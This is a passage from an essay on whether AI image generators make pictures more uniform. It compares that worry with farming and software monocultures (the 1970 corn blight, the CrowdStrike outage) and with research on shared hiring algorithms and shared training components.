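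Statistics like Cowen's would also not measure the effect of an image generator. An imported film is a finished foreign work, so officials can count it and set a quota. A poster that a shopkeeper in Mumbai makes with an American model would count as Indian, even if the composition, light and faces came from the model, so a quota on foreign pictures would not apply to it. Rules about defaults or training data would address the problem more directly, but they would involve governments in deciding what a typical family or breakfast looks like.

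### Websites before AI

Design can converge without AI or a dominant supplier. In *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design*, Goree, Doosti, Crandall and Su studied websites from 2003 to 2019 and found that the sites grew more alike after 2007. They attribute this to the move to phones and to shared software libraries, which give designers ready-made buttons, menus and grids.

Thousands of independent firms made those pages, but they used the same few components and designed for the same small screen. The example supports the worry about shared components more than the worry about giant companies. Some convergence is also useful, since a visitor who has learned one menu can use the next.

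The study also provides a baseline. Websites had been growing more alike for years before the students built their similar-looking sites with AI. If the average difference between websites had already been falling by 2 per cent a year, and fell by 3 per cent a year once people began building them with AI, at most a third of the later decline could be due to AI. Finding out whether generators have made a country's pictures more uniform requires a similar series starting well before 2022, with photographs, advertisements and illustrations from that country, and a measure of style as well as subject.

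## Comparisons with monocultures in farming, software and decision-making

Critics of concentrated image generation often borrow the word "monoculture" from farming to describe many independent users relying on one system, variety or component. They usually worry that such reliance works well until something goes wrong, and then all the users suffer at once. The standard example is the American corn crop of 1970.

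### The corn blight of 1970

Commercial corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines. Seed companies used to pull the pollen-bearing tassels off one line so that it could not fertilise itself. In the 1960s they avoided this work by breeding in a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which leaves a plant without working pollen (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn*, 2025). By 1970, 85 to 90 per cent of American corn carried the trait, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

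Nobody knew that the gene behind the trait also made the plants very susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, which had been a minor disease in the United States. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, traces the new race to the Philippines in 1961. It reached a few Midwestern fields in 1969, and between late February and late August 1970 it spread from Florida to Minnesota and Ontario.

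In July 1970, forecasters expected US corn to yield 83.1 bushels an acre, but by December the estimate had fallen to 71.7. The shortfall was 13.7 per cent, though Bauer gives it as 15, and drought in the western Corn Belt caused some of it. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* puts the loss from the blight at about 16 per cent, or roughly $8 billion in today's money.

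Corn yields recovered to a record in 1971, mostly because cool, dry weather held the fungus back, though farmers had also planted more resistant seed than expected. Pataky (2020), in *The Corn Blight of 1970*, recalls that plant scientists had identified the cause and a likely remedy before the epidemic ended. Resistant seed was widely available after one cycle of seed production, and the 1972 yield was 10 per cent above any earlier yield.

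Some specialists think textbooks make too much of the 1970 corn blight. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* treats it as bad luck that followed from a useful technology, not a blunder by breeders. A commenter on the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) recalled showing plant scientists about 70 years of changes in American corn yields with the dates removed, and said nobody could pick out 1970. This suggests the loss was not exceptional, but it doesn't change the explanation of why so many fields failed together.

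Farmers in 1970 could choose from many brands of seed. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* recounts the activist Pat Mooney's complaint in 1979 that the many brand names had "disguised the fundamental genetic uniformity" of the seed. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* notes that crops can differ in almost every respect and still share one gene that exposes them all to the same disease. Image generators from different companies can likewise share a weakness if they use the same text encoder or beauty filter.

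Diversity doesn't always protect a species either. American chestnut trees were genetically varied, and a fungus destroyed nearly all of them anyway.

### Windows and the CrowdStrike update

Security researchers compared software to farm monocultures long before image generators existed. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's software and so had the same weaknesses. A worm that could infect one machine could therefore infect nearly all of them. They cited one estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of consumer operating-system sales in the United States in 2002, and another that put its share of use above 97 per cent. They recommended using more than one operating system, much as farmers plant more than one crop.

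The report's publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft for years. The report's lead writer, Geer, lost his job at the security firm @stake afterwards, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

In July 2024 a defective update, rather than a worm, made many computers fail together. The security company CrowdStrike had sent out the update to its protection software, Falcon. It affected only Windows machines, not Mac or Linux computers, according to CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners*. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, reported that it hit 8.5 million devices. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to fix each computer by hand unless their organisation could automate the repair.

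The outage supports Geer and colleagues only in part. Macs kept working in organisations that used them alongside Windows, but so did more than 99 per cent of Windows computers. One company's security program failed, and the damage was large because of who used it. Airports, for example, had delays. An image generator with 1 per cent of the market could similarly do more harm than its share suggests if, say, every school textbook publisher relied on it.

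Running several systems also has costs, and it may protect an organisation less than it seems to. Suppose each operating system has a 2 per cent chance a year of a failure that stops every computer running it. An office with one system has a 2 per cent chance of losing everything. If it divides its computers equally between two systems that fail independently, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.04 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half is

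1 − 0.98² = 0.0396,

or about 4 per cent. The average loss is the same in both cases. An office that can work with half its computers is much safer with two systems. One that needs all of them has almost doubled its risk, and it also has to pay people to maintain both. Geer and colleagues themselves acknowledged that other systems suffer when Microsoft's are infected.

### Two firms and one ranking

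In the corn and CrowdStrike cases, reliance on one component caused harm only when something went wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared system can also make decisions worse when it is working normally, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

In one model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same one to both firms. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

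In their simplest example, the vendor's algorithm ranks candidate A first and C second, while one firm's staff prefer B. If only the other firm buys the algorithm, the two firms hire A and B. If both buy it, they hire A and C, which is a worse pair if B is better than C.

That is one draw, and staff make mistakes as well. To compare averages, one needs a rule for how often mistakes happen. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking φ times less likely. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0 to any firm, and φ is 2 for staff and 2.2 for the algorithm. For the staff, the correct order has a weight of 1, the two orders with one mistake have 1/2 each, the two with two mistakes have 1/4 each, and the fully reversed order has 1/8. The weights add up to 2.625. The best candidate comes first in the correct order and in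 one of the orders with one mistake, so staff put that person first with probability

(1 + 1/2) / 2.625 = 0.57.

The algorithm does so with probability 0.60. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 4.78 | 4.68 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 4.99 | 4.74 |

Each firm gains by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both buy it, each gets 4.74, less than the 4.78 each would get if neither did. This is because the best candidate goes unhired only if both firms pass that person over. When the firms share the algorithm's ranking, this happens whenever the algorithm puts the best candidate last, which is 12.4 per cent of the time. When each firm relies on its own staff, both staffs have to make a mistake, which happens 11.6 per cent of the time, even though either staff alone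 is less accurate than the algorithm.

The two firms together do best when only one of them buys the algorithm. Their hires are then worth about 9.7 in total, compared with 9.6 if neither buys it and 9.5 if both do. In this example, a good algorithm therefore does no harm as long as one firm keeps judging independently.

The losses in these examples are small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, with a different pattern of errors, two firms lose about 4 per cent. In another, three firms get 0.551 each with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one common model of errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

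In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Robert Kleinberg (not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos study a more general hiring model with any number of firms and sources of advice. They show that when every firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the firms' hires are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of advice.

An example shows that the limit of one half cannot be improved. Suppose one candidate is worth 1, another slightly less than 1, and a great many others nothing. One tool always ranks the best candidate first but ranks the rest at random. Another places both good candidates at random positions near the top. If every firm uses the first tool, one firm hires the best candidate and the others almost certainly hire someone worth nothing. If every firm used the second, they would hire both good candidates and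 get nearly twice the total value, but no firm gains by switching to it alone.

The guarantee assumes that no hire has negative value, and that rankings are at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If a tool is biased so that the right order can be only 0.8 times as likely as the wrong one, the guaranteed share drops from 50 to 39 per cent. If the bias has no limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos find their result reassuring. A guarantee of half is weak by itself, but together with the small losses in the 2021 examples it suggests that shared rankings usually cause only small losses on average. Neither paper tested this on real hiring.

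The result doesn't carry over directly to pictures, because two shops can use the same picture but two firms can't hire the same person. It fits better where people select pictures. If several developers filter their training data with the same strict beauty score, they all discard the same paintings, such as the Picassos that the LAION predictor scored low. If each team used its own judges, even less consistent ones, some of those paintings would probably be kept.

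### Shared data and shared models

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied the harm to firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied the people whom every system fails, such as a job applicant rejected by every employer's software. They noted that 700 companies, including more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 100, used hiring tools from one vendor, HireVue.

Their measure compares how often everyone fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

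homogenisation = observed rate of failure by all systems / product of the systems' separate failure rates.

If three systems each fail 10 per cent of people independently, all three will fail 0.1 per cent of people. If all three are observed to fail 1 per cent, the ratio of observed to expected shared failures is 10. This ratio measures how similar the systems' failures are, separately from their accuracy, since three systems can each be right 90 per cent of the time whether or not they fail the same people.

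Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems sharing training data or models will fail the same people more often. They first tested the effect of sharing data, using German credit records, American census records and a third dataset. They trained models for different tasks either all on the same people's records or each on different people's records from the same dataset. Sharing records generally led to more failures on the same people, but average error rates were almost identical, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

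There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the training sets grew. The effect of size matters for image generators, because companies that don't share data with each other still train on enormous collections from much the same web.

The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some based on the same pretrained model, CLIP, and others trained from scratch. Under the hypothesis, the systems based on CLIP should have failed on the same faces as one another more often, but this happened more with the systems trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that these picked up quirks of the small celebrity collection, whereas CLIP had already been trained on a much broader one.

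Among the systems that started from CLIP, those that left it unchanged and trained only a small final layer were more alike than those that adjusted the whole model. Tests with text gave a similar result. But a method that left 99.92 per cent of the original model's numbers unchanged produced systems no more alike than full retraining did. How much of a model two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how similarly they behave. A small add-on to FLUX might change its pictures a great deal or hardly at all, and only comparing the pictures would show which.

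### Failing together and losing alternatives

Reliance on one source can cause many failures at once, and it can also cause permanent loss. The corn blight caused only the first kind of harm. Many fields failed together, but the older, resistant corn still existed, so seed companies could return to it. CrowdStrike's customers also had their computers fail at the same time, but they could restore everything they lost.

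The other harm is the loss of alternatives, which can happen without any failure. The Seed Savers Exchange, a group that preserves old varieties, found 4,963 non-hybrid vegetable varieties in North American mail-order catalogues in 1984. Of these, 54 per cent were each available from only one company. By 1987 there were 15 fewer companies, and most of those lost were small ones with unusual varieties. Gardeners had fewer kinds of seed to choose from if a crop failed, even though none had.

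Image generators already cause failures of the first kind, because one company's content rule, or one model's mistake about the Ghanaian dumpling banku, reaches all of that company's users. More suppliers help only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three generators each get banku wrong 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a user who tries all three will fail

0.6³ = 0.216,

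or about 22 per cent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes because the web has few pictures of banku, the user fails 60 per cent of the time. The man from Myanmar who wanted a picture of Rohingya people seems to have met a failure of this kind.

The second harm would be the loss of skills and styles that people no longer practise. If art directors stop commissioning ink drawings because generated ones are good enough, fewer illustrators will learn to ink, and fewer will be able to teach it. The fall in the number of artists on the stock-image site may be a first step towards this, but many who left may still draw for other clients. There is no good evidence yet that any style has died out because of image generators.

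### How far the comparison holds

A blighted field yields less grain, and a crashed computer won't start, but a conventional picture of a lake still does its job, and the person who asked for it may be delighted. The harm is the lack of variety across all the pictures taken together. The comparison with monocultures therefore fits content rules and cultural mistakes, which lead to refusals and wrong depictions, much better than it fits the spread of golden sunsets. That spread is more like a supermarket that sells only one kind of apple, where the apples are good but people who like other kinds have nothing to buy.

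Switching image generators is easier than replacing a planted crop or changing operating systems. Farmers who had already planted vulnerable corn in 1970 were stuck with it until the next season. Windows users needed it to run their programs, open their files and exchange documents with other people. An ordinary picture file opens in any program, and a user can try another generator within minutes. Switching is harder for a comic artist who needs a consistent character, or for a business that has built a model's behaviour into its products. Most people may also not look for an alternative if they don't notice a problem.

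**Restoring lost variety from archives.** Images seem safer than crops because digital pictures last well and cost little to copy. But gene banks show that stored material isn't always usable. The National Academies report that breeders' main complaint about gene banks is missing information, which forces them to test large numbers of samples almost blindly. Genes from old varieties also need repeated crossing with modern ones before most breeders will use them.

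Picture archives have a similar weakness, since a generator can learn little about a folk costume from a scan labelled "textile, 1890". The Hungarian proposal for museums to supply captions in local languages would do for pictures roughly what breeders do for old seed. An archive of ink drawings also does not preserve the skill of making them. People can revive a craft from surviving examples, but this is slower than planting stored seed, and part of the craft may be lost if no practitioner is left to ask.

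**Whether images face anything like a pathogen.** Uniform corn was dangerous because a fungus could exploit it. Pathogens evolve to exploit common hosts, and *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* gives two cases in which this took less than 30 years. Breeders introduced Texas cytoplasm into corn and a gene into oats, and in each case a fungus that exploited the change later caused an epidemic.

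Concentration makes attacks on image generators more rewarding, as it did with the worms that targeted Windows. Someone who finds a way round the safeguards of the most popular model can use it wherever that model runs, and forgers have most to gain from learning to remove the most common watermark. Concentration can also speed up the defence, because one company can correct its own servers for all users at once, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair individual machines.

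For pictures that look alike, the closest equivalent to crop disease may be boredom. A disease that spreads best among the most common plants gives rare ones an advantage, and viewers who tire of a familiar look would give unfamiliar pictures a similar one. In farming, it took a lost harvest to correct uniformity. The correction for pictures could do less damage, but only if there are still people or models that can make something different.
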